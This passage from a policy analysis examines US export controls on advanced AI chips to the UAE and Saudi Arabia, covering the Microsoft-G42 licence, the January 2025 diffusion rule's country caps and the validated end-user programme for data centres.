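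Whatever the cause of the delay, KAUST lost roughly half of the chips' useful life for frontier training, if a generation of chips stays useful for that purpose for about four years, as the Institute for Progress estimates. The machine was still powerful when it arrived, ranking 18th in the world and first in the Middle East in November 2025. But chips received at the end of 2025 would have come too late for a laboratory that had planned to train a competitive language model in 2024.

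### Microsoft's partnership with G42

In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was to join G42's board, and G42 would run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud. The Biden administration reportedly brokered the deal (Nover, 2024). Bloomberg reported in May that the ability to get export licences was a major part of the negotiations, which had followed months of talks with US officials. The partnership offered the administration a way to push Chinese suppliers out of the UAE's technology industry while an American company ran the data centres.

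The two companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, it is a contract between two private companies. In a November 2025 statement, Microsoft described how they drew it up in close consultation with the US and UAE governments, and adapted it after hearing from Republicans and Democrats in both houses of Congress. It commits both companies to meet or exceed US standards in several areas:

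- **Security** covers computer systems and the buildings themselves.
- **Technology transfer** includes compliance with export controls.
- **Customer checks** require the companies to know who is using their services.
- **Data protection and responsible AI** concern how they handle information and what they do with the technology.

The customer checks were the part most relevant to the fear of Chinese access, because US rules at that time did not generally require anyone to ask who was renting computing power abroad. The US government could back up the contract because BIS can revoke any licence without notice, and a licence is void from the start if the applicant made a false statement to get it. Microsoft therefore had its own reasons to watch what G42 did.

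Members of Congress were concerned that G42 could transfer powerful American AI technology to China, according to a Reuters report carried by The Edge Malaysia. They asked for an official assessment of the company's ties to the Chinese government, military and Communist Party before the deal went ahead. The assurance agreement set rules for G42's future conduct but did not answer their questions about what it had already done.

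Officials held up the chip exports over the same concern. In September 2024 Smith told the Financial Times that the government needed to provide "clarity and consistency" on export controls. BIS approved the licence that same month, according to one of the three people who spoke to Axios. The approval became public when Axios reported it on 7 December. Microsoft and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

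The date of Microsoft's application is not public. If the company applied when it announced the investment, the review took about five months. That would not necessarily have broken the 90-day limit, because talks over conditions can pause the count.

### What the 2024 licence required

Under the strict conditions Axios's sources described, Microsoft had to bar personnel from countries under a US arms embargo and anyone on the Entity List from the facility. The ban covered people physically in China, the Chinese government and the staff of any organisation headquartered in China. One source said it also applied to individuals under Treasury sanctions. Two sources said the licence prohibited using the facility or its chips to train models for people from the embargoed countries.

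The training ban controlled how a Gulf data centre's customers used the chips after delivery, which the general rules could not do until November 2026. It was also stricter than the later rule, which allows some Chinese use without a licence. But the reported ban covered training and not inference, so it is unclear whether a Chinese company could have paid to run a finished model in a Gulf data centre. It is also unclear whether "people from" an embargoed country included, for example, a Chinese citizen employed by an Emirati university.

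The licence covered a facility that Microsoft operated. The 2023 rule gave American owners no formal advantage, but in this case American control seems to have made approval easier. G42 could use computing power through Microsoft's cloud without receiving the chips itself. Microsoft had to enforce the conditions, and it had far more to lose in Washington than a local operator would. Some risk remained, because Microsoft would still depend partly on its partner for honest information about users.

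### Microsoft's chips under two administrations

Microsoft later said that under licences from the Biden years it had already built up computing power in the UAE equal to 21,500 of Nvidia's A100s, using a mixture of A100s, H100s and H200s. It said the Trump administration gave it permission in September 2025 to ship the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s, using Nvidia's newer GB300s.

Neither figure is a count of physical chips. With a TPP of 4,992 for each A100, the Biden-era total converts to H100s as follows:

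21,500 × 4,992 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 6,800

By the same method, the September 2025 licences covered the equivalent of about 19,100 H100s. These conversions are approximate because Microsoft may have calculated its equivalents differently. They suggest that Microsoft had more than twice as much computing power in the UAE under Biden-era licences as KAUST had ordered in 2023, which is hard to reconcile with any claim that the Biden administration had closed the Gulf to advanced chips. However, Microsoft called itself "one of the few companies" to have obtained such licences, so its experience was not typical.

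Licensing remained slow after President Trump took office. He visited the Gulf in May 2025 and announced large AI projects, including a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. But his administration issued no licences to ship AI chips to the UAE until September, when Microsoft received them. Microsoft said the new licences were based on "updated and stringent technology safeguards", which it did not describe in detail.

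In The National's *UAE secures Nvidia GPUs* (2025), the analyst Mohammed Soliman called Microsoft's announcement "a shift from blanket restriction to managed diffusion" and pointed to security guarantees that Emirati officials had given over the previous year. "Blanket restriction" overstates the earlier policy, given what Microsoft had already shipped. But the scale of the approvals had changed, and US officials were about to let Gulf companies buy large numbers of chips themselves.

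### The approvals for G42 and Humain

In early November 2025 a senior Microsoft executive predicted that other American companies, and possibly G42, would be next to receive licences, according to Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* (2025). On 19 November the U.S. Department of Commerce authorised exports to both G42 and Humain. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed them to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. This limit applied to each company separately, according to Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025).

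Each approval would provide about five times all the computing power that Microsoft had brought into the UAE under Biden, even if a GB300 were no more powerful than an H100. The real multiple is higher because the GB300 is faster. Still, the approvals covered only a small part of what the buyers wanted. Humain had said the same day that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, about 17 times as many as its approval covered.

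The department published the conditions only in general terms. Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and BIS would monitor them continuously. The department added that BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", which suggests that the two sides were still working out some details. The statement did not show whether the companies could rent chips to Chinese customers, or whether they faced the same training ban as Microsoft. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the government relaxed its safeguards when it began approving Gulf buyers directly.

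The department's official reasons had also changed. It justified the approvals as a way to promote American dominance in AI and linked them to the partnership agreements Washington had reached with both countries. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*, the UAE's ambassador, Al Otaiba (2025), credited sustained talks between the governments and pointed to Emirati investment in American data centres, energy and chip factories.

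A year later there was still no public count of the chips delivered. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, described the Gulf's approvals and plans in November 2026 but gave no delivery figures. The clearest sign of progress in Saudi Arabia was an October 2026 agreement between Humain and Nvidia to install around 27,000 processors. The first phase was due to start in the last quarter of 2026, with large-scale deployment planned from the middle of 2027. If these are the first chips Humain receives under its approval, more than half a year of the delay came after BIS granted it, and the causes of that part of the delay would have to include construction, power and supply.

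The project is planned to have up to 84 megawatts of capacity. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 megawatts, or about 60 per cent, is for an unnamed American customer. An American tenant would leave less capacity for Chinese tenants, although Humain would still have to vet whoever used the rest.

The limit of 35,000 probably matters much less to G42 since BIS exempted the company from the licence requirement in July 2026. Freifeld reported that the exemption also covers American companies in the UAE such as Amazon, Apple and xAI. Humain has no such exemption, so its suppliers will have to go through the licensing process again if it wants the rest of its 600,000 chips.

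### Bargaining or indecision

The Biden administration may have delayed licences to win concessions from Gulf buyers, or because its officials were still arguing about what they wanted.

The dealings with G42 look like bargaining, in which American officials got good terms in return for chips the company badly wanted. After Sheikh Tahnoon received the American list of demands in June 2023, G42 announced its break with Chinese suppliers and investments. An American company then joined its board, both firms accepted binding security rules, and BIS licensed the chips with tight limits on who could use them. Bloomberg's sources also said officials meant to use the slowdown to negotiate who would manage and secure data centres.

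Bargaining works best when the other side knows the terms, but in May 2024 officials had not settled what counted as a large order, and four months later Microsoft's president was still asking for clarity. Emirati officials complained that nobody had explained what they would gain by cutting further ties to China. By the autumn the administration had opened a programme to approve data-centre operators in advance and was considering national caps. Friedland saw these as an attempt to keep profitable chip sales going without letting the chips fall into the wrong hands. That is a reasonable aim, but the administration was still designing its system a year after imposing the licence requirement, so it had probably not worked out its terms beforehand.

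The Saudi record looks more like indecision than deliberate pressure. There is no public sign that Washington gave Riyadh a list of demands like the one it gave Sheikh Tahnoon. In the month of the slowdown, Saudi Arabia agreed a deal for the Chinese computer maker Lenovo to build a research centre in Riyadh, and news broke of the Aramco fund's investment in Zhipu. If officials were holding back chips to make the kingdom reduce its Chinese ties, the pressure had not yet worked.

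The Trump administration's record complicates both explanations. It openly wanted to sell chips to the Gulf, yet it took about four months after the president's visit to license Microsoft and six to approve G42 and Humain. Some of the delay under Biden may therefore have come from the time needed to agree security terms for very large data centres. Trump's officials may also have been bargaining, though for investment in the United States rather than a break with China.

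On the public evidence, the Biden administration used licences as leverage over G42, where it had specific demands and could check whether the company met them. For most other buyers, officials more likely had not agreed on a policy. Those buyers had to wait without knowing what changes, if any, would get their orders approved.

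## The January 2025 country caps

In the autumn of 2024, some US officials wanted to limit how many advanced chips each Gulf country could buy in total. The rule that BIS issued in January 2025 set such limits for most of the world and gave Saudi Arabia the same allowance as Switzerland and India. It would have let each country import computing power equal to about 50,000 H100s between 2025 and 2027. BIS dropped the rule before companies had to comply.

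### The debate in autumn 2024

The idea of country caps became public in October 2024, when Bloomberg, citing unnamed people, reported that US officials had discussed limiting export licences for particular countries. The Spokesman-Review reprinted the story as *US weighs capping exports of AI chips from Nvidia and AMD*. The officials were focusing on Persian Gulf states, which wanted more data centres and had the money to build them. The talks were at an early stage, but the idea had gained support in the preceding weeks. The caps would have built on BIS's validated end-user programme, which BIS had opened to data centres a month earlier.

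Officials disagreed about how much bargaining power the United States had. Some thought a real foreign alternative to Nvidia's chips was a long way off, so Washington could be strict. Others feared that if American chips became too hard to buy, China would take those customers. Some also saw licences as a way to make companies reduce their ties to China. Other concerns, about surveillance and espionage, had little to do with China.

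The first group was right about 2024, when the best Chinese chips still trailed American ones. But a cap lasting until the end of 2027 would also have to account for the chips Huawei might be selling by then.

The Biden administration delivered a comprehensive policy a week before leaving office, although Bloomberg had expected this to be difficult in Biden's last months. By early January, when Bloomberg reported the details, the plan had grown from a limit on certain countries to a limit on most countries. Nvidia called this "a major shift in policy" (Fortune, 2025). There was a practical case for the wider limit, because if BIS had capped only the Gulf, a company that reached the limit in Abu Dhabi could have built its next data centre in Malaysia, where most buyers needed no licence.

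### Three groups of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion on 13 January 2025 and published it in the Federal Register two days later. BIS justified the rule mainly by the risk that advanced AI models could be misused, for example to help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction or to support cyber attacks and mass surveillance.

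BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) required a licence worldwide for the most powerful data-centre chips, those in 3A090.a. It also sorted countries into three groups, which people soon called tiers.

The first group contained the United States and 18 allies: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Companies headquartered in this group could receive chips at sites within it under a licence exception. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said that "no restrictions" applied to these sales. This was nearly accurate, but buyers still had to certify, among other things, that they would not pass the chips to companies from outside the group without permission. A Saudi company could not use the exception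 for a data centre in Paris, because its headquarters were outside the group.

The rule kept the presumption of denial for applications to supply China, other countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau, or companies based in any of them.

Every other country fell into the middle tier and got a cap. In ChinaTalk's podcast *AI Diffusion Export Controls*, recorded after the rule's release, Lennart Heim of the think tank RAND noted that the middle group had previously included only certain countries, such as Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Vietnam. The rule therefore kept the two Gulf states in that group and added most of the world to it.

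### What counted against the cap

The rule allotted each middle-tier country 790 million TPP for the three years from 2025 to 2027. In H100s:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000

BIS added up the TPP it had licensed to a country since the start of 2025. Chips exported before then did not count, so those Microsoft had already installed in the UAE would not have reduced the country's allowance. Because BIS counted licences, an approved order would use up part of the cap even if the chips took another year to arrive. Applicants had to submit a purchase order, and BIS would generally license no more than the quantity on it. This made it harder for one company to reserve a country's allowance for chips it had no firm plan to buy.

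BIS would review applications with a presumption of approval while a country was below its cap, and under a "policy of denial" once the country reached it. All buyers in a country drew on the same allowance, and the rule reserved no share for anyone. Heim pointed out that if Amazon's cloud business applied first, for example, less would remain for everyone else. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* included an online table of how much each country had used, so companies could see what was left.

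BIS said it had set the allowance for three years to give the industry predictability. It published no figures for later years, because security needs, international politics and the AI industry were changing. Instead, it planned to review the allocations annually with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense.

Several kinds of sale did not count. The cap covered only chips in 3A090.a, so buyers could import as many weaker ones as they liked without using it up. Data-centre operators that BIS had approved by name had separate limits. There was also an exception for small orders, which let a single buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP each calendar year without a licence:

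26,900,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 1,700

The White House said that the overwhelming majority of chip orders were smaller than this, especially those from universities, medical institutions and research organisations. This would have been a real improvement for a buyer who had waited months for a licence.

To stop companies from splitting up large orders, BIS applied the limit to the ultimate parent that owned the chips, across all its suppliers. If officials treated Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund as the parent of the companies it owned, all of them would have had to share one allowance of 1,700 H100s a year. The buyer had to sign a certificate, which the exporter sent to BIS within 30 days of shipping. Exporters also had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s.

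These checks would not have stopped a determined smuggler. One buyer's annual allowance would have covered the roughly 1,600 H100s in the ALX Solutions case, and smugglers could have used several apparently unconnected front companies. However, sellers had previously needed no licence to supply most buyers in Singapore, so even a signed certificate would have given investigators more evidence than they had before.

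Governments could raise their country's cap to up to double, about 100,000 H100s, by giving the United States assurances on export controls, clean energy and technology security. BIS listed no countries as having done so when it issued the rule. The offer partly answered an Emirati complaint about the 2023 rule, which had offered nothing in return for closer cooperation. But *Silent Saboteurs*, a paper from the research firm Rhodium Group (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025), found no way for a middle-tier country to earn a place among the allies. Even if its government cooperated, the country's companies would still be subject to a cap.

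### A Saudi order for 100,000 H100s

Suppose a Saudi company wanted 100,000 H100s for a single site. The order would total 1.58 billion TPP, twice the kingdom's allowance. How much the company could get would depend on whether Saudi Arabia had signed an agreement with the United States and whether other Saudi buyers had applied first. The table shows four cases, with all figures in H100s. Two of them assume that BIS had already licensed 3,000 H100s to another Saudi buyer, as many as KAUST ordered in 2023.

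| Situation | Saudi cap | Company could receive | Shortfall | Left for other buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement, no earlier licences | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 0 |
| No agreement, 3,000 already licensed | 50,000 | 47,000 | 53,000 | 0 |
| Full agreement, no earlier licences | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Full agreement, 3,000 already licensed | 100,000 | 97,000 | 3,000 | 0 |

In every case the company would have exhausted the cap, and other Saudi buyers would have had to rely on small orders or approved operators until the end of 2027. A university that wanted 3,000 H100s could still have bought them over two calendar years if it qualified for the small-order exception. The company might have used the same exception to buy another 1,700 chips a year, but that would have added only about 5,100 over three years. To build the whole site without an agreement, the company would have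 needed approval as a named operator or an American partner with that approval.

The cap was set in TPP, so it would cover far fewer chips as they became more powerful. If each chip had three times the TPP of an H100, the ordinary Saudi cap would cover only about 16,700. Goujon and colleagues warned that the caps risked becoming obsolete as AI systems evolved. Software was improving too. A week after BIS issued the rule, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that matched a leading American one using a fraction of the computing power. A cap of 790 million TPP would therefore have covered fewer chips each year, but developers could have done more with them. BIS could have adjusted the cap in its annual reviews, though it had promised the industry a three-year plan.

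The cap of 50,000 H100s would have allowed the Gulf far more computing power than it had been getting, but it was small compared with some data-centre plans. It was about seven times the computing power that Microsoft had built up in the UAE under Biden-era licences. At about $30,000 a chip, the price mentioned on the ChinaTalk podcast, the whole allowance would have cost $1.5 billion. Jimmy Goodrich, a RAND consultant, said on the same podcast that some governments were considering spending $5 billion to $10 billion on data centres. Elon Musk's company xAI had already announced an American cluster of 100,000 H100s, twice what the rule allowed all Saudi buyers together to import in three years.

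Saudi Arabia's later plans were much larger. Humain wanted 600,000 Nvidia chips, at least 12 times the abandoned cap. Even the 35,000 GB300s approved for the company in November 2025 would have exceeded the ordinary cap, since a GB300 scores well over 1.4 times as much as an H100.

### The Gulf states compared with Switzerland, Poland and India

The rule gave the UAE and Saudi Arabia the same cap on H100s and better chips as Switzerland, Poland and India. All five countries also had the same presumption of approval below the cap, policy of denial above it and chance to double their allowance.

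The change was much bigger for the other three countries. Before the rule, a Polish company with no Chinese parent could buy any number of H100s without a licence, while Gulf buyers already needed one. The rule would have given Gulf buyers a published cap and, according to the White House, a quick route for small orders. But it would also have removed the possibility, which had existed in theory since 2023, of getting licences for an unlimited number of chips.

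Goujon and colleagues wrote that the rule also fractured the EU's internal market, since Germany and France were in the top group and Poland was not. The White House said it chose the 18 allies for their strong protection of technology and for technology industries that fitted US interests, but its fact sheet did not explain what Poland, a NATO member, lacked. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) instead described the 18 as countries that had explicitly sided with Washington on China.

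BIS still treated the Gulf states differently from Switzerland, Poland and India for the weaker data-centre chips in 3A090.b. It kept the 2023 licence requirement for these chips, which covered the UAE and Saudi Arabia but not the other three countries. This made little practical difference, because Gulf buyers could usually rely on the existing exception for such chips.

A second difference may have been a drafting mistake. The section on small orders made the exception available everywhere, including the Gulf, except Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. But another part of the EAR, which BIS amended in the same rule, omitted the small-order exception from its list of the only exceptions exporters could use for these chips in D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries outside A:5 and A:6. Read literally, this meant a Saudi university would have needed a licence for ten H100s, while a Swiss one could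 buy them without one. BIS probably did not intend this, since the White House presented the exception as a way to speed up harmless orders around the world. A careful exporter would still have asked BIS before shipping anything to Riyadh.

Officials could also have treated the Gulf states differently in practice, despite the equal cap. The cap limited how many chips a Gulf country could get but did not guarantee that it would get them. Officials still had to approve each large order, and a presumption of approval had not prevented long waits since 2023. They could also choose which governments to offer an agreement.

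### Whether one cap suited every country

An obvious objection is that countries differ in population. India has about 1.45 billion people and the UAE about 11 million, yet both could import up to 50,000 H100s. That is about 34 chips per million people in India and 4,500 in the UAE, roughly 130 times as many. Per person, the cap was very generous to the Gulf.

Countries also pose different risks. Dylan Patel, an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis, said on ChinaTalk that Malaysia had added around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, much of it for Chinese companies. BIS gave Malaysia the same allowance as Switzerland. The cap also counted the chips a country received, regardless of who used them. A Gulf data centre would have used the same amount of the allowance whether it rented every chip to Chinese companies or served local hospitals.

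BIS said it wanted to reduce the risks from the "unchecked proliferation" of the most advanced models and the largest clusters. If large clusters are the danger, it makes sense to give countries the same cap regardless of population, because 50,000 chips can train the same model in a small country as in a large one. However, a national cap is a crude way to limit cluster size. The rule allowed one company to put all 50,000 chips into a single site, but stopped a country from spreading 60,000 across 30 sites too small to pose that danger.

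The White House gave a different reason for the cap, saying it ensured that American technology was available to "foreign governments, healthcare providers, and other local businesses". On this view, the allowance was for ordinary local needs, and anyone with bigger plans could use another route. But local needs grow with population, which strengthens India's complaint. An Indian hospital system would have had to compete for the same number of chips as one serving the UAE. The small-order exception would have helped, but only with purchases of up to 1,700 H100s a year.

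The administration had a better answer on risk, because it planned to tell safe buyers from dangerous ones by vetting companies and negotiating with governments rather than by relying on the cap. A country with good controls could double its allowance, and a trustworthy operator could build data centers outside it. This was a more sensible way to judge the UAE than by its place on a missile list. It also meant the cap mattered most for buyers BIS had not vetted, and a fixed limit is a reasonable precaution for them.

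The caps would have done less to prevent smuggling than their size suggests. CNAS's central estimate for smuggling into China in 2024, about 140,000 chips, is less than the combined caps of three countries. The middle tier included more than a hundred countries, so buyers could have moved to another when one reached its cap. The worldwide licence requirement, which BIS could have imposed without any caps, was probably more useful against smuggling because it finally brought Malaysia and Singapore under review.

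The caps looked equal but would have restricted the Gulf most, because few other middle-tier governments both wanted 50,000 H100s at one site and could pay for them. Officials had started with the Gulf in mind. The unequal effect was defensible if they thought that any government outside the alliance should have to negotiate before buying a cluster of that size. The limit did not depend on evidence that the UAE or Saudi Arabia had misused chips.

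### How the rule ended

The Biden administration issued the caps a week before it left office. BIS gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, so the incoming Trump administration had four months to decide whether to keep it. Goujon and colleagues thought the rule's goals overlapped neatly with an "America First" AI policy, but they called its design highly interventionist and expected heavy revisions. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* also called the rule interventionist, because it controlled how many chips companies could import, where they could install them and how they had to protect them.

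Chip companies objected loudly. Heim said on ChinaTalk that he had not seen such a public backlash against export controls before, and wondered how much of it was due to real losses and how much to the chance to kill the rule under a new president. Foreign governments also protested. The U.S. government's docket recorded 67 public comments (BIS, 2025).

On 8 May the Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that the administration had signalled that it would repeal the rule and replace it with something simpler, but had reportedly not made a final decision. On 13 May, two days before the deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that BIS promised to formally rescind the rule through the Federal Register and issue a replacement later.

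The announcement returned Gulf buyers to the 2023 licence requirement, with no national ceiling. When the Commerce Department approved sales to G42 and Humain six months later, it set limits for each company rather than for each country.

The decision had larger effects in South-East Asia. Exporters to Malaysia and Singapore had been due to start applying for licences on 15 May, whoever the buyer was, but did not have to for another 18 months. Much of the investigation into Megaspeed's imports took place during that time.

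BIS did not formally repeal the rule until 19 November 2026, when it removed most of the text, including the small-order exception and the other provisions that had supported the tiers. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept a licence exception for companies that make or store chips before delivery to customers outside the arms-embargoed countries. BIS also kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, according to the firm.

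## Approval of named data-centre operators

Data-centre operators that US officials had vetted and approved could receive chips without a licence for each shipment, and those chips did not count towards their country's cap. BIS opened this route in autumn 2024 and expanded it in the diffusion rule, but no Gulf operator is publicly known to have gained approval through it. In July 2026 the Trump administration created a separate list of approved buyers for the UAE, with far fewer published conditions, but no equivalent list for Saudi Arabia.

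### The data-centre programme of autumn 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security had run a validated end-user (VEU) programme for years, but only for buyers in China and India. Approved sites included a Boeing composites plant in Tianjin. On 30 September 2024, the bureau's *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024) announced that data centres could now apply. The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), took effect two days later.

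An operator could apply for a site in any country where advanced chips needed a licence, except those under a US arms embargo. That let in the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Approval covered nearly everything on the control list that a data centre needs, but not military goods or items controlled for missile reasons. The application had to include:

- a list of current and potential customers, unless the law or exceptional circumstances prevented it
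- any dealings with organisations on US blacklists and sanctions lists
- plans for guarding the building, protecting the network and vetting staff
- an account of how much computing power each use would need
- a plan for keeping banned suppliers out of the supply chain.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, chaired by Commerce, decides on applications. A successful operator would receive a letter listing what it could import and on what conditions. For example, BIS said the operator might have to shut out people working for countries of concern, keep the computing power it sold to such countries below a threshold, and admit US inspectors.

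Every six months the operator had to report its stock of chips, how it was using them, and who its customers were. It could move chips between its own approved sites in a country but could not pass them to another company there. BIS could suspend or revoke the approval at any time.

The customer reports dealt with rental more directly than a one-off hardware licence could, because officials would see an updated customer list twice a year. Officials would still depend on the operator to name the real customer behind a front company, though they had the right to examine the operator's records on site.

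Officials would also consider whether the host government had given assurances about the safe use of the technology, and BIS told interested companies that their governments would need to approach the Commerce and State Departments. In G42's case, the government's involvement would have been a weak independent check, because the UAE's national security adviser is also the company's chairman. But if the Emirati government had made a promise, Washington could have held it responsible if G42 broke its word.

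BIS expected only ten applications. It had not published a minimum security standard or a limit on the number of chips, so a Gulf company could not know in advance what it would have to do or how many chips it could buy. An unsuccessful applicant could still apply for ordinary licences.

### Universal and national status

The Bureau of Industry and Security's diffusion rule, issued in January 2025, filled in many of these details and split the programme in two according to where a company was based.

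Universal status was for companies headquartered in the United States or the 18 allies in the top tier. One approval let a company build data centres almost anywhere outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, provided that it gave BIS 180 days' notice before sending chips to a new site. Three limits applied to the total AI computing power that the company owned, including that of its parents and subsidiaries:

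- It could place no more than 25 per cent outside the United States and the 18 allies.
- It could place no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside that group.
- A US company also had to keep at least half of the total in the United States.

National status was mainly for companies based elsewhere, such as G42. Each approved company got a limit for each country in which it operated, and the limit rose over time:

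| Period | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1,583 million | 100,000 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 2,690 million | 170,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 4,273 million | 270,000 |
| All of 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

These were running totals, so a company with 270,000 H100s at the end of 2026 could have added only 50,000 in 2027. BIS chose figures about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size it thought developers would need to train the most advanced models.

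Several companies in one country could each use the full limit. Two approved Emirati operators could have owned 640,000 H100s between them in 2027, almost 13 times the country's ordinary cap. The cap therefore mattered much less to a government whose companies could pass the vetting.

The owner of the chips had to apply for approval. If another company operated them, the owner and the operator both needed approval, so a Gulf investor could not avoid scrutiny by buying the chips and hiring an American company to run them.

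### How an American company could divide a million chips

Suppose a US cloud company with universal status owns computing power equal to one million H100s and wants to place as much of it as possible in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh. The 7 per cent limit allows 70,000 in each country:

1,000,000 × 0.07 = 70,000

The two sites would hold 140,000 of the 250,000 chips that the company could place outside the allied group. It could put the remaining 110,000 in other middle-tier countries, for example 70,000 in Malaysia and 40,000 in India. At least 500,000 would have to stay in the United States, and the other 250,000 could go to allies such as Japan or Britain.

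The company could place slightly more in the Gulf if it already had a million H100s elsewhere and bought new ones for both sites, because the purchase would increase the total on which BIS calculated the percentages. If x is the number at each site:

x = 0.07 × (1,000,000 + 2x)

x ≈ 81,400

The rule's chip limits did not clearly favour an American company with universal status over G42. With national status, G42 could have owned about 80,000 H100s in the UAE by the third quarter of 2025 and 320,000 in 2027. An American company with universal status could place only 7 per cent of its worldwide total in the UAE, so it would have needed about 4.6 million H100s worldwide to place 320,000 there. American companies as a group had more room, since the 7 per cent limit applied to each company separately. An American company might also have been able to use national status to build a very large site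 in Abu Dhabi, because BIS wrote that companies from any country outside Macau and the arms-embargoed group could apply for it "with certain limitations".

The advantage for American operators lay more in the conditions attached to approval. G42 could get national status only if the UAE had an arrangement with the US government, and could lose it if either government ended the arrangement. An American company could qualify without such an arrangement, although BIS might stop it from operating in a country that withdrew from one.

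American operators and G42 also faced different limits on how they could use their chips. The conditions barred approved operators from training the most advanced closed-weight models outside the allied group without permission. An American company could train such a model in Texas and run it for customers from its own data centre in Abu Dhabi. G42 could not train one at home or store the weights of one at a site it both owned and operated. To serve Gulf customers from a local data centre, OpenAI or Google would have had to choose a site owned or run by a company from the allied group.

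This preference was partly based on security, since US authorities have more power over American companies. But BIS also wanted to preserve American leadership in AI and wrote that American developers might need large clusters abroad. The rule protected American companies' market share as well as their model weights. A Gulf company that met every security standard still could not have competed on equal terms for the most valuable hosting work.

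### Security conditions and the routes to China

The Bureau of Industry and Security listed 19 conditions for approved operators in a supplement to the EAR. The conditions covered all three ways Gulf chips could help China, but some better than others.

The conditions covered **onward shipment** best. An operator needed permission to transfer advanced chips to anyone located or headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. It had to agree a shipping plan with the supplier, record who held the chips at each stage, check the delivery, and report any loss, theft or tampering within 30 days. Further conditions dealt with tampering after installation, seizure of the chips, and disposal of old ones. A buyer like Megaspeed, whose sites held far fewer processors than it had imported, would have had to explain the difference in its next report.

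Each operator had to account for its chips site by site twice a year. Read literally, part of this condition covered only sites in the allied group of countries, which would have excluded the Gulf. This was probably a drafting mistake, since another part required totals for countries outside the group too.

The rule restricted only some rentals of computing power. Operators could not support Chinese military or intelligence bodies, or rent out computing power for a Chinese company to train a model above the rule's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. They could let a Chinese company train smaller models, run finished ones, or adapt an advanced model using up to a quarter of the computation originally used to train it.

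The threshold of 10²⁶ operations was high. If H100s run at 40 per cent of their theoretical 16-bit speed, a plausible rate for a large training run, reaching it takes about 2.9 million chip-days. A Chinese customer renting 5,000 H100s would need some 19 months, by which time its model would probably be out of date. With 50,000, it would need about two months. The condition would have stopped a frontier laboratory from moving its main training to the Gulf, but a company with smaller needs could have rented there for years. In this respect it was looser than Microsoft's 2024 licence, which reportedly prohibited any model training for people from the embargoed countries.

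The most detailed requirements covered **leaks of models and know-how**. Operators had to meet the US government's security standard for its own most sensitive unclassified cloud systems, and have an accredited outside assessor confirm this every year. Server areas could not have windows, and sites needed either constant patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. The weights of advanced models had to be kept on machines that no other organisation used. Operators also had to limit how fast data could leave through any connection to the weights, because an intruder limited to a slow connection may need months to copy a large model.

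The conditions also barred operators from giving unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or another embargoed country. People who had worked for Chinese companies needed extra vetting. These rules could be hard to apply in the UAE, where companies recruit most of their skilled staff from abroad.

Several conditions applied to all three routes. Operators and their parents and subsidiaries could have no ties to the Chinese military, including research agreements. They had to stop depending on Chinese suppliers for advanced chips and certain networking equipment. They also had to stop depending on any equipment that US telecoms regulators had listed as a security risk, including Huawei's. Finally, they had to follow American restrictions on investing in Chinese technology and report Chinese shareholders with stakes above a small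 threshold.

G42 had already done some of this by removing Huawei hardware. Its reported transfer of Chinese investments to Lunate would have been harder to assess, because Lunate was neither its parent nor its subsidiary, although Sheikh Tahnoon oversaw both companies. Officials could still have asked about Lunate, because the conditions let them consider counterintelligence concerns about a company's owners and managers. They would probably also have raised Peng Xiao's earlier work with Huawei.

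Together, these conditions covered the ties and practices that had actually worried officials. Their main weakness was the cost of compliance. A large cloud company could spread the audits and paperwork over dozens of sites, while a university such as KAUST would have had to meet the same standard for a single machine or stay with licences and small orders.

### Whether any Gulf operator qualified

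There is no public record of BIS approving an Emirati or Saudi operator under the 2024 programme or for national status. BIS had said it would list approved operators in the EAR, so any approval should have appeared there. The known deliveries instead went ahead under licences granted to Microsoft, G42 and Humain.

*New BIS License Types C76* (2025) announced codes for exporters to use when declaring shipments under each status. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the diffusion rule before exporters had to comply with most of it. BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* still contained the conditions in late August 2026, although nobody in the Gulf had obtained the status.

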